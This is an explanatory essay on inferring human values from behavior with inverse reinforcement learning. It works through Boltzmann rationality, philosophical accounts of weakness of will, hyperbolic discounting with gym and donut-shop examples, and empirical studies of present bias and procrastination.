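# Modeling weakness of will and bias when inferring values from human behavior

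## What it means to infer values from behavior

Inferring values from behavior means working out what people care about from what they do. Economists do this when they use past car purchases to estimate how drivers would respond to a new tax, and social networks do it when they use past clicks to choose which posts to show. The usual assumption is that people do roughly what they value, but they often put things off, give in to temptation, act on mistaken beliefs and break their own resolutions.

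*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A program with a log of this person's days could predict tomorrow's cigarette almost perfectly and still be wrong about what the person values. *Adult Smoking Cessation* (VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues) reports from a national survey that 67.7% of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit. Just over half tried to within the year, and 8.8% succeeded. Interviewers learned of the wish to quit by asking about it, and cigarette sales figures alone would have given little reason to suspect it.

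### Reward functions, policies and planners

In the formal version of the problem, a *state* is the situation a person is in, such as being at home at nine in the evening with a packet of cigarettes on the table. An *action* is something the person can do there, such as lighting a cigarette or leaving the packet alone. The *reward function* assigns each combination of state and action a number for how much the person values it. The *policy* describes what the person does in every state, usually by giving a probability for each action. For example, the probability of smoking might be 0.9 at home in the evening and close to zero in a hospital ward. An observer can learn at most the policy, because no one can see the reward function directly.

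*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines a *planner* as a function that takes a reward function, which represents what a person values, and returns a policy, which describes how they act. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, irrationality and bias, including forgetfulness and short-sightedness. An observer knows only the policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this is not enough to determine both the planner and the reward function.

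*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers values from behavior by assuming the planner, meaning how people turn values into actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and a machine finds a good policy by trial and error. This works for chess, where the reward can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Nobody knows how to write such a function for scrambling an egg, so IRL looks for the reward function that would explain how people behave. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published use of IRL, in Google Maps. A model with 360 million parameters learned from 110 million trips how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the routes it recommended were 16 to 24% better on a global measure of quality.

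Copying what people do is simpler than inferring a reward function, but it reproduces their mistakes and is a poor guide to situations they haven't faced. An assistant that copied the smoker would keep buying cigarettes, while one that knew what the smoker valued might help with quitting.

The inference itself is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The observer lists candidate reward functions and gives each a starting probability. For each candidate the observer then runs the assumed planner forward, to see how likely that reward function would have made the observed actions, and multiplies the two numbers:

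P(reward function | actions) ∝ P(actions | reward function, planner) × P(reward function)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still need to be rescaled to add up to one. Probability shifts toward reward functions that would have made the observed behavior likely. The data affect the result only through the middle term, which the planner determines, and the calculation still produces an answer if the planner is wrong.

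### Boltzmann rationality

The simplest planner always picks the best action. Except when actions tie, it does the same thing every time it is in the same state, so a smoker who abstains for a single evening would contradict it. Most work therefore models people as making random errors. Skalse and Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three planners that IRL researchers most often assume: perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality, and causal entropy maximisation, a close relative of Boltzmann rationality that adds a bonus for randomness to the reward.

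Boltzmann rationality takes its name from a distribution in physics. Its formula is

P(a|s) ∝ exp(β Q(s,a))

Here P(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s. Q(s,a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking that action and then choosing as well as possible, with later rewards discounted. The exponential function, exp, turns these values into positive numbers, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities. β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 the choice is completely random, and as β grows without limit the choice approaches perfect optimization (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*).

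*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the exponential form of the choice rule, starting with a step that goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959. Suppose the odds of choosing one action over another depend only on the difference in their values, whatever else is on offer. With three actions, the odds of the first over the second times the odds of the second over the third must equal the odds of the first over the third. Differences in value add while the odds multiply, and the only increasing function that turns sums into products is an exponential.

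The condition can produce implausible predictions. If a smoker who abstains one evening in ten is offered a second, equally good brand, the formula predicts abstention about one evening in nineteen, as though having a choice of brands weakened the smoker's resolve. Pitis acknowledges that the condition fails for similar actions, and offers it as a rule for designing artificial agents, which leaves open how well it describes people.

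Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the same formula to train language models. People compare two responses, and a reward model learns scores on the assumption that people choose the higher-scoring response more often, by a margin that depends on β. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out that developers typically hold β fixed, which treats every departure from a person's real preferences as uniform noise.

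### Ninety evenings out of a hundred

Suppose a person spends 100 evenings at home with a packet within reach, and smokes on 90 of them. Treat every evening as the same state with two possible actions, and set β to 1. The odds of smoking are nine to one, so

exp(Q(smoke) − Q(abstain)) = 9

Q(smoke) − Q(abstain) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

The method estimates that smoking is worth about 2.2 units more to this person than abstaining. With 100 evenings of data, the 95% interval runs from roughly 1.5 to 2.9. With 10,000 evenings at the same rate, or about 27 years, it narrows to between 2.13 and 2.26. The calculation doesn't use the smoker's regret. The smoker's fear of lung disease doesn't lower the estimate either, because Q already counts later consequences. The fear only raises the estimate of the pleasure, which must now outweigh the disease by 2.2 units.

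Assuming a less rational smoker, that is, a lower β, does not allow the model to infer a wish to quit, because β changes the size of the estimated gap but never its sign. Halving β doubles the gap to 4.4 units, and doubling β halves it to 1.1. Which of these is right cannot be determined from behavior alone, since *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that estimating β requires a case where the reward is already known. If abstaining were worth one unit more than smoking, a person with β = 1 would smoke on about 27 evenings in 100. Lowering β raises that number, but only up to 50, the rate for someone choosing at random, so no level of noise would lead someone who values abstaining more to smoke on 90.

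Under this assumption, whichever of two actions a person takes more often in a given state is always inferred to be the one they value more.

Random error makes a person miss the better action now and then, but with enough data the better action still stands out as the more common one. Systematic error pushes choices the same way each time, so more data only make an observer more confident in the wrong answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list some systematic errors that psychologists have documented, including loss aversion, anchoring on a first impression, and misjudging very high and very low probabilities.

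*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Anyone who knows that people underestimate how long such work takes will conclude that the student wanted to finish earlier. Under a model that treats mistakes as random noise, it is equally likely that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

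Checking predictions will not expose the mistake, because a model that puts the gap at 2.2 units correctly predicts smoking on 90% of future evenings. Steinhardt and Evans make the general point that machine learning is good at matching observable data, but that a good match does not ensure correct estimates of unobservable quantities.

Economists, who developed much of the same mathematics independently, often interpret the randomness differently. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the person chooses optimally every time, and the choices look random because the observer lacks some of the person's information. On the ten evenings without a cigarette, the person might have had a sore throat or an asthmatic guest. This is a reasonable explanation of those evenings, but it still treats smoking on the other ninety as the best choice by the person's own values. *Estimating cognitive biases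 with attention-aware inverse planning (2025)* still describes IRL methods as assuming optimal behavior plus decision noise.

### What philosophers mean by weakness of will

Philosophers have argued about the smoker's predicament since Plato, calling it *akrasia* or weakness of will. Most later writers start from Donald Davidson's 1970 definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out in three conditions. A person does something intentionally, believes that an alternative is open, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered.

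Some philosophers have denied that people ever freely act against their own judgment of what they ought to do. R. M. Hare held that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something will do it if they can. On his view, a smoker who lights up while saying "I ought not to" is either unable to stop or merely repeating what other people think. This is very close to the assumption built into Boltzmann rationality, since both imply that a person's conduct reveals their values. J. L. Austin replied that people often give in to temptation quite calmly, as when a dinner guest helps himself to two portions of ice cream, perhaps against his principles but without losing control.

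Davidson thought weak-willed action clearly happens, but he also accepted two principles that seem to rule it out. The first is that people more strongly want to do whatever they judge better. The second is that if people act intentionally and believe they are free to choose, they do what they more strongly want to do. He tried to reconcile the principles with weak-willed action by arguing that weak-willed people judge that the reasons on balance favor an option without concluding outright that it is better. A detective can similarly find that the evidence points to a suspect without concluding that the suspect is guilty. Michael Bratman objected with the case of Sam, who is well into a bottle of wine, says outright that it would be best to stop, and keeps drinking.

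Alfred Mele drops the first principle. He holds that how strongly a person wants something can differ from how highly they rate it, particularly when the reward is near. This account seems the most useful for interpreting the smoker's hundred evenings. The 2.2 units may be a fair measure of the strength of the desire to smoke but a bad measure of how the smoker ranks smoking against abstaining.

Richard Holton thinks the whole tradition has picked the wrong phenomenon. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, he argues that weakness of will is unreasonably revising a resolution in response to the very desires it was meant to defeat. Someone convinced by the arguments for giving up meat might eat it anyway. He is weak-willed if he has vowed to stop and keeps failing. If he cheerfully admits that he never intended to stop, he is akratic, and odd, but few people would call him weak-willed. A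 person who resolves on a whim to go two days without water and drinks after one is not weak-willed either, because it is reasonable to revise that resolution.

Holton describes a smoker who prefers giving up for good soon to not giving up, but who, each time a cigarette is on offer, prefers smoking it to resisting it. One more cigarette is compatible with giving up soon, so the smoker can act on the stronger desire every time and never quit. Over a hundred evenings, the smoker makes a hundred choices about single cigarettes, but never the choice between quitting and not quitting that the wish to quit is about.

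The two definitions require different evidence. Davidson's depends on a judgment the smoker holds while lighting up, which the act itself does not reveal. A resolution can leave traces, such as a discarded lighter or a promise to a friend, but no record of conduct can show whether abandoning it was reasonable. Ordinary speakers seem to use both ideas. In a later study with Joshua May, *What in the world is weakness of will?*, Holton conceded that neither his earlier account nor Mele's was quite right. He proposed that the everyday notion is a loose cluster, with several factors affecting whether people apply it.

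Smoking is an awkward example because nicotine is addictive. Nick Heather treats addiction as a special kind of akrasia, in which people act against both their present judgment and their past resolutions. Edmund Henden disagrees, arguing that addicts often act from habit, without much pleasure, and that many try very hard to stop. If Henden is right, some smokers' behavior is not weakness of will. Holton advises readers troubled by this to substitute an innocuous habit in the example.

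### Three ways to smoke against one's values

The same ninety cigarettes can come from different failings. One is a preference that changes with time. In the morning the smoker wants an evening without cigarettes. At nine o'clock, with the packet in reach, the smoker wants one and thinks it worth having. By the next morning the first preference has returned. Hyperbolic discounting, which gives disproportionate weight to rewards that are close in time, produces this pattern. If the smoker had made a resolution, Holton would call this weakness of will. Davidson's definition does not cover it, because the smoker's judgment at nine o'clock has changed along with the desire.

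Another smoker falsely believes that their brand is harmless. This person wants good health, plans sensibly and sticks to the plan, so neither definition of weakness of will applies. But an observer who assumes that the smoker knows the risks will conclude that the smoker cares little about health.

Temptation can also overpower judgment. At nine o'clock this smoker knows the risks, still thinks it better to abstain, and lights up. This is Davidson's case, and also Sam's. Evans and colleagues built their models to handle changing preferences and false beliefs. Someone who sees the better course at the moment of choice and does not take it needs a different model, one that allows a gap between what people judge best and what moves them to act.

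The three smokers also respond to different remedies. Good information about lung disease might be enough for the smoker who believes the brand is harmless, but the tempted smoker already has it. Having no cigarettes in the house may do more for the smoker whose preference changes by nine o'clock.

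## Inferring preferences from agents who discount hyperbolically

The smoker whose preference changes by nine o'clock has no single ranking of smoking and abstaining. To learn anything about the smoker's values from this behavior, an observer needs a model of planning that produces the change in preference. The most common model starts from a formula for how quickly a reward loses weight as its delay grows.

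### The discount curve

Under *hyperbolic discounting*, a reward that is t days away counts for

1 / (1 + kt)

of what it would count for today. The constant k sets how steep the curve is. With k = 1, a reward has its full weight today, half of it tomorrow, and one thirty-first of it in thirty days.

Evans and colleagues show the effect with two sums of money. With k = 1, someone who discounts this way takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to them today. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, because 110/32 is about 3.4 and 100/31 is about 3.2. But on day 30, the person takes the $100. The preference switches nine days before the $100 is due, when each sum is worth $10. Any k above 0.1 produces a reversal between these two sums.

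This happens because one more day of waiting halves the weight of a reward if the wait starts now, but reduces it by only about 3% if the wait starts in thirty days. Real people show the same pattern. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, recall a classic example from the economist Richard Thaler, in which people who would rather have one apple today than two tomorrow tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one apple in a year.

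*Exponential discounting*, the usual assumption in both economics and reinforcement learning, weights a reward t days away by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Each extra day multiplies the weight by the same γ, however far off that day is. A person with γ = 0.9 therefore always prefers the $100, and a person with γ = 0.95 always prefers the $110, however far away the rewards are.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, call a way of discounting temporally consistent if delaying two streams of rewards by the same amount never changes which one the person prefers. They credit Robert Strotz (1955) with a proof that only exponential discounting is temporally consistent. Suppose a person is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a reward of x one step later. If the person must remain indifferent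 when both rewards are delayed by n steps, then the weight on rewards at step n + 1 must be 1/x times the weight at step n, for every n. Each step therefore multiplies the weight by the same number, which is exponential discounting.

### The gym membership

A discount curve alone does not determine what a person will do. Someone whose preferences change over time may not want to carry out their earlier plans, and people can handle this in different ways. Skalse and Abate use a gym as an example. A person can buy a membership or go home, and a member can exercise or go home. Buying has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and going home 0. Exercising also brings a benefit of 30 one step later. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1.

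| | Reward | Weight at the start | Value at the start | Weight after buying | Value after buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy membership | −1 | 1 | −1 | | |
| Exercise | −16 | 1/2 | −8 | 1 | −16 |
| Enjoy the benefit | 30 | 1/3 | 10 | 1/2 | 15 |
| Total | | | +1 | | −1 |

At the start, the full plan is worth +1 and going home is worth 0, so the person wants to join and exercise. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −1 and going home is still worth 0, because moving one step closer doubled the weight of the effort but raised the weight of the benefit by only half.

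A *resolute* agent keeps to the preferences it had at the start. It buys the membership and exercises, which is close to what Holton means by strength of will. A *naive* agent makes the best plan by its current preferences and takes the first step, without considering that it may want something else later. It buys the membership and then goes home. A *sophisticated* agent never joins, because it foresees that it would then go home, and buying the membership and going home is worth −1.

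All three agents have the same reward function. The resolute agent collects an undiscounted total of 13, the sophisticated agent 0 and the naive agent −1, the worst possible result. If the gym sold a contract that forced members to exercise, the sophisticated agent would pay up to 1 unit extra for it, because at the start it too would like to join and exercise. The naive agent would see no need for the contract.

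An observer who assumes exponential discounting has trouble explaining a naive agent who buys a gym membership and then goes home instead of exercising. Someone with consistent preferences wouldn't buy a membership they didn't plan to use, so the observer must attribute the purchase to random error or conclude that the agent values membership for its own sake. The problem is harder to notice with a sophisticated agent, who expects to skip the gym and so doesn't join, because this agent looks just like someone with no interest in fitness.

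Adding noise does not remove the difficulty. Skalse and Abate define a noisy version of each type by applying the Boltzmann formula to its values. With β = 1, the noisy naive agent buys a membership about 73% of the time and, having bought one, exercises about 27% of the time. The noisy sophisticated agent exercises just as rarely but buys only 27% of the time. A consistent agent who halves the weight of a reward at every step (γ = 1/2) would behave exactly like the sophisticated one, even though the consistent agent never wants to join and exercise. Skalse and Abate also prove general theorems about what such data leave ambiguous.

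Under exponential discounting the three types behave the same way, which is why work on IRL could ignore the distinction for so long. Under hyperbolic discounting, a resolute agent may need to track time as well as its surroundings, because the right action in a given state can depend on how long ago it made its plan. A sophisticated agent may have several equally valid ways to behave, because each choice depends on its forecast of later ones. Skalse and Abate leave open which type fits people best.

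### Running the planner backward

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman turned naive and sophisticated agents into planners and inverted them. They began with an agent who does not discount at all. It chooses by the Boltzmann rule, with expected utility EU in place of Q, and EU has a recursive definition:

EU(s, a) = R(s, a) + E[EU(s′, a′)]

R is the reward function, and E is the average over the next state s′ and the action a′ that the agent expects to take there. To judge an action, the agent therefore has to predict its own next action, which requires predicting the one after that, and so on until the task ends.

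Hyperbolic discounting adds a counter, d, for how far ahead the agent is looking:

EU(s, a, d) = R(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

When the agent actually acts, the delay d is 0. When it imagines acting three steps from now, it divides the reward at that step by 1 + 3k, where k is the discount rate.

The two types differ only in how the agent predicts a′. A naive agent assumes that its next choice will follow its present preferences, as though the delay were still d + 1. A sophisticated agent correctly assumes that it will choose as though the delay were 0.

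At the entrance to the gym, the naive agent imagines the member's decision with weights of 1/2 and 1/3. Exercising is then worth −8 + 10 = +2, so the agent expects to exercise. The sophisticated agent uses weights of 1 and 1/2, gets −16 + 15 = −1, and expects to go home. A resolute agent would need a different change, in which d keeps increasing, rather than returning to 0, while the agent acts. Evans and colleagues did not include that type.

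Their agents can also hold false beliefs, in the form of probabilities such as a 90% chance that a shop is open, and average over them when planning. That leaves five unknowns: the agent's beliefs, its reward function, its discount rate k, its noise level β, and its type, meaning whether it discounts at all and, if so, whether it is naive or sophisticated. Bayes' rule applies to all five together:

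P(beliefs, R, k, β, type | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, R, k, β, type) × P(beliefs, R, k, β, type)

In the calculation for the smoker's hundred evenings, the planner was fixed and only the reward function was unknown. Here the planner is unknown too, so the agent's actions are evidence about both. Evans and colleagues gave each unknown a uniform starting probability over a bounded range, divided the continuous unknowns into a grid, and had a program work through the combinations. The output is a probability for each combination of planner and reward function. It might give high probability to a naive agent who slightly prefers salad, some to a very erratic agent who prefers donuts, and almost none to a reliable agent who prefers donuts.

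### The donut shop and the café

Evans and colleagues tested the method on a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop, and two branches of a donut store. Each place gives one reward on arrival and a second one step later, so the grid can include food that is especially tempting when the agent is at the door.

Alice sets off for the café along the shortest path, which goes past the second donut branch. When she gets there, she goes in and eats a donut. If she wanted a donut all along, she should have gone to the first branch, which is nearer to where she started. If she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. Her route is a mistake in both cases, but a naive agent who values the café more would take it.

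In a made-up example that ignores the delayed rewards, suppose k = 1 and Alice values the café at V and a donut at D. The first donut branch is three steps from the start and the café is seven. After she walks three steps toward the café, the second branch is one step away and the café is four. She sets out for the café only if V/8 is greater than D/4, so V must be more than 2D. She gives in at the second branch only if V/5 is less than D/2, so V must be less than 2.5D. Her route therefore implies that she values the café between 2 and 2.5 times as much as a donut. The calculation by Evans and colleagues similarly implied that either Alice's choices were very noisy, or she was naive and valued the café more than the donut, but not too much more.

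Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated. She knows she would stop at the second branch, so she takes a longer way around to the café. Suppose the detour makes the trip eight steps instead of seven. Without noise, she takes it only if V is between 2.25 and 2.5 times D. Below that range she prefers the nearby donut from the start, and above it she would walk past the shop anyway. Evans and colleagues also found this balance, with the detour most probable when the value of the café and the discount rate rose together.

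Beth's route has another possible explanation if the noodle shop, which lies in the same direction, has closed. She may have wanted noodles, walked there thinking the shop was open, and settled for the café. The calculation kept this explanation alongside temptation and noise. It also linked belief to preference, so her route suggests that she likes noodles if she probably thought the shop was open, but isn't evidence either way if she probably knew it was closed.

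In the last case, an agent makes three trips, going to the donut store twice and to the café once, by Beth's detour. A model that doesn't allow preferences to change infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the detour as random error. The full model gave a probability of 0.59, with a margin of 0.05, that the agent prefers the café. This probability rose when Evans and colleagues lowered the prior probability of very noisy behavior, because noise is the main rival explanation for the detour.

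### Comparing the model with human judges

Because Alice and Beth are fictional and cannot be asked what they value, Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same walks. They reasoned that everyone has practice working out what others want in familiar settings.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw two trips that suggested the walker preferred the café, and then saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew that the walker had accurate information. They then rated the plausibility of four explanations on a scale of 1 to 3. The explanations came from a pilot study in which people had written their own. People rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, ahead of a wish for variety, a liking for long walks or a plain preference for donuts. These ratings depended a good deal on the earlier trips, from which people could already infer which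 restaurant the walker liked.

In the second experiment, people saw one walk, this time with no history and no assurance that the walker was well informed. They wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice and 40 for Beth. Some wrote that Alice did not know about the nearer donut branch, some that she liked the second branch better, and some that "the temptation was too much to fight". Evans and colleagues sorted the answers into four categories and matched each to a setting of the model. For example, they modeled not knowing about the nearer branch as Alice believing there was less than a 15% chance that it was open.

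The model's three leading explanations for each walk matched those of the human judges. Both rankings placed false beliefs and ordinary preferences above changing preferences. The model does so because temptation explains the walks only if the rewards fall within a narrow range, as the made-up distances show, while a false belief explains them across a much wider range.

In the third experiment, 50 people judged which restaurant the agent preferred, based on the three trips with two donut visits. The café was the choice of 54% of them, and the model gave it a probability of 0.59. Evans and colleagues take this as a sign that people do not simply assume that someone's most frequent choice is what they value most.

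That reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. If each person answered once, 54% means 27 people against 23. The paper's 95% margin of 7 points already includes an even split, and the usual formula for 50 single answers gives a margin closer to 14. The two figures also measure different things. The model's 0.59 is one reasoner's degree of confidence, while a 54% vote could come from 50 people who were each quite sure but disagreed. Still, the participants didn't choose donuts by a wide margin, as they would have if they had only counted visits.

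The starting probabilities also matter. Suppose the ratio of V to D is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5. The values that would produce Alice's lapse then cover a tenth of the range. If the ratio could go up to 10, the same values would cover only a twentieth, and temptation would be half as good an explanation of the same behavior. The choice of bounds therefore affects the inference, even though uniform probabilities look neutral.

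Evans and colleagues named two priorities for further work, which were to use more realistic settings and to find a standard other than human judgment. The second seems more important. Agreement with human judges shows that the method interprets people roughly as other people do. If people are too quick to see temptation in each other's behavior, a method that matches their judgments will have the same bias.

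### Present bias in economic data

Economists working on dynamic discrete choice, the counterpart of IRL that Rawat and Rust survey, had been fitting models of this kind to real choices. They mostly use a simpler curve, *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, which multiplies every future reward by a fixed present-bias factor and then discounts it exponentially. With a factor of 0.83, for instance, any reward that is not immediate loses 17% of its weight before ordinary discounting begins. The curve drops sharply at the start, where the hyperbola bends smoothly, but it produces the same kind of preference reversal.

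Abbring and colleagues list three applications of models with hyperbolic discounting. Fang and Wang (2015) used one to study women's decisions about mammograms, and others applied similar models to welfare benefits and to the demand for insecticide-treated bed nets. Abbring and Daljord later showed that Fang and Wang's main proof, which was meant to show that the data could determine the discounting, was incorrect and incomplete. Abbring and colleagues think the models may well be sound anyway.

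Their own analysis covers sophisticated agents and relies on circumstances that change what a choice leads to later without changing its immediate reward. With two such circumstances, only a finite number of combinations of present bias and ordinary discounting can fit the data, each with its own reward function.

The present-bias factor and the ordinary discount factor are difficult to estimate separately in practice, because the trade-off between now and the next period depends on their product. A present-bias factor of 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.95 give 0.76, as do a present-bias factor of 0.95 and a discount factor of 0.8. The first person is patient but strongly tempted by immediate rewards, while the second is merely impatient. Abbring and colleagues found that datasets of realistic size estimate the product well but the individual factors poorly. They suggest looking for behavior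 that shows a preference reversal more directly, such as paying to restrict one's own later options.

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, ran an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 people, the nearest real-life equivalent to Skalse and Abate's example. They modeled people as partly naive, because a person can expect some trouble with self-control and still underestimate it. They then compared each person's actual and perceived self-control problems with their willingness to sign a contract committing them to attend. The planners in the donut experiments, by contrast, have either complete foresight or none.

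Estimates of how much of their own present bias people foresee vary widely. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, 100 participants chose over seven weeks how many tedious transcription tasks to do, either immediately or on later dates. They chose 10 to 12% fewer when the work was immediate, which gave a present-bias factor of 0.83. By comparing these choices with participants' predictions, the researchers estimated that people understood only 9 to 18% of their bias, which would make most people close to naive.

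A newer online experiment by Cerrone and coauthors, which a journal accepted in May 2026, found more foresight. Participants chose 14% fewer tasks when the work was immediate, and had predicted they would choose 10% fewer. Cerrone and coauthors also argue that earlier estimates can go wrong by assuming that people foresee their behavior equally well with money and with effort. How well people foresee their behavior matters to an observer inferring their preferences, because a naive person's unused gym membership is a sign of wanting to exercise, while a sophisticated person with the same wish leaves no such sign.

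### Procrastination outside the laboratory

Procrastination is the other real-world behavior on which researchers have tested these models. In *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior*, Le Bouc and Pessiglione (2022) first had people choose between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later, such as 5 pieces of sushi now or 10 in a week, and between smaller and larger efforts at different delays. Among the 43 people in the main version, a hyperbolic curve with separate discount rates for reward and effort fitted the choices better than a quasi-hyperbolic one. On average, people discounted effort more steeply than reward.

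Discounting effort more steeply than reward is enough to make someone put off a worthwhile task. Suppose completing a form brings a reward of 12 and takes an effort of 10. If delay shrinks both at the same rate, it also shrinks the net value of 2, so doing the form today is best. But if the discount rate k is 0.1 for the reward and 0.5 for the effort, doing it tomorrow is worth 12/1.1 − 10/1.5, or about 4.2. That is more than the 2 from doing it today, and the same comparison will favor waiting again the next day.

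Le Bouc and Pessiglione then sent people home with ten administrative forms to return within 30 days or lose their payment for the study. Six never returned them. The researchers used the laboratory choices to predict how long the other 37 would delay. A model in which the person decides again each day did better than one in which the person sets a date at the start and keeps to it. In the terms of the gym example, the participants looked more naive than resolute. But the predictions correlated only weakly with the real delays, at 0.29, which accounts for about 8% of the variation between people.

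In *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world*, Zhang and Ma (2024) followed psychology students at New York University who had to take part in seven hours of research during a 109-day semester. They estimated each student's hyperbolic discount rate from choices about real money. Among 84 students, steeper discounters did their hours later on average, with a correlation of 0.28. The relationship between discount rate and the day a student finished was not statistically significant. The result is also in tension with the French study, in which Le Bouc and Pessiglione found that people's discounting of effort predicted delay but their discounting of reward did not.

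Chebolu and Dayan (2024), in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, used records from the same course to ask how many different planners could produce the delays, and simulated three students. The first discounts exponentially and expects the reward only at the end of the semester, so working late is the best plan and the student sticks to it. The second discounts effort more steeply than reward. In the first week, this student plans to start two weeks later, then postpones by another two weeks when that time comes, and keeps doing so until the deadline is close. The third does not discount and is waiting for an interesting study to come along.

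All three simulations produced students who did most of their work near the deadline, but only the second student acts against an earlier intention. An observer who assumed that weakness of will explained every late finish would misread the other two. The error would be worse for the third student, whose delay disappears when some discounting is added. Chebolu and Dayan suggest experiments that could distinguish the three explanations. Paying people the moment they finish would rule out the first, and making every task equally boring would rule out the third.

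They made this comparison by eye. *Now or later*, a newer study of the same course, fitted a model to the students' individual records and found that discounting, effort and the chance of completing the work all helped to explain the delays. It inferred discount factors from when students worked, and these correlated with their answers about impulsivity and procrastination and with their choices about money. This is better support than the donut experiments could offer, because the answers and choices came from the same students whose behavior the model explains. But these measures only check how students discount, and none of these studies independently measured how much a student valued the course credit.

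IRL research on human behavior has also turned to a related limitation, that people look only a few steps ahead. Skalse and Abate treat a fixed planning horizon as another form of non-exponential discounting, with full weight up to some number of steps and none after it. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, relaxed this cutoff by letting the depth of planning vary with the situation and using a learned estimate for everything beyond it. They tested their method on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. It predicted people's next action with 65% accuracy on the road and 72% on the highway, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. The two methods learned consistent reward functions, so the gain seems to have come from a better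 account of how people plan rather than of what they want.

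## What choices over time leave hidden when the discounting is known

Skalse and Abate proved that an observer generally cannot infer a person's rewards from behavior well enough to calculate what the person would do if their preferences stayed the same over time. This holds even if the observer knows exactly how steeply the person discounts, whether the person is naive or sophisticated, and how often the person takes each action in each state. Reward functions that fit the behavior equally well can still differ in which actions they make best.

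### Two reward functions for the same gym visits

In the gym example, a naive agent with k = 1 and reward function A buys a membership and then goes home. Reward function B describes a very different person, who likes being a member and enjoys exercising but has a bad knee that hurts afterward. Going home is worth 0 under both.

| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Buy membership | −1 | +1 |
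| Exercise | −16 | +4 |
| One step later | +30 | −10 |
| Value of exercising, once a member | −16 + 30/2 = −1 | 4 − 10/2 = −1 |
| Value of buying, at the start | −1 + 2 = +1 | 1 + 0 = +1 |
| Undiscounted total if they buy and exercise | +13 | −5 |
| Undiscounted total if they buy and go home | −1 | +1 |

The value of buying includes the value of what the agent expects to do next. Under reward A, the agent expects to exercise, which looks worth 2 from the start. Under reward B, exercising looks worth 4/2 − 10/3, or about −1.3, so the agent expects to go home, which adds 0.

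Every choice has the same value under both reward functions, so the noisy version of the agent behaves identically under both for any β.

But the right advice for the two people differs. Without discounting, or with any exponential discount factor above about 0.59, the person with reward A should join and exercise, while the person with reward B should join and go home. An assistant trying to correct a person's lack of willpower could not tell from the gym's records whether it was helping them get fit or damaging their knee.

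A sophisticated agent would reveal the difference between A and B, because it joins under B and stays away under A. But if the reward for buying in B is −1 instead of +1, it stays away under both. It knows it would go home after joining, so buying is worth −1 in both cases.

The same problem arises with the smoker's hundred evenings. Suppose the smoker is naive with k = 1, and the harm from a cigarette arrives one step after the pleasure. Smoking on 90 evenings implies that the pleasure minus half the harm is 2.2. This fits a smoker who gets 2.2 units of pleasure and no harm just as well as one who gets 12.2 units of pleasure and 20 units of harm. The second smoker loses 7.8 units overall with each cigarette and so, unlike the first, has a reason to quit.

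### Potential shaping

A general recipe produces pairs like A and B. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), known as its *potential*. Two reward functions differ by *potential shaping* if, in every state,

Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the differences between actions stay the same. Boltzmann choice depends only on those differences.

For an agent who discounts exponentially, there is a simple way to produce this shift:

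R₂ = R₁ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives an extra γΦ(s′) on entering the next state s′ and loses Φ(s′) one step later, on leaving it. To an agent with discount factor γ, the gain and the loss are worth the same, so they cancel. The ambiguity is harmless as long as the observer keeps the same γ, because all the reward functions that fit the behavior then make the same actions optimal.

Rewards A and B differ by a loan of this kind. The state after exercising has a potential of 40, so reward B gives the agent 20 more for exercising and takes away 40 one step later. At the gym, the hyperbolic agent values the later loss at half its size, so the gain and loss cancel. For someone who doesn't discount, they add up to a loss of 20.

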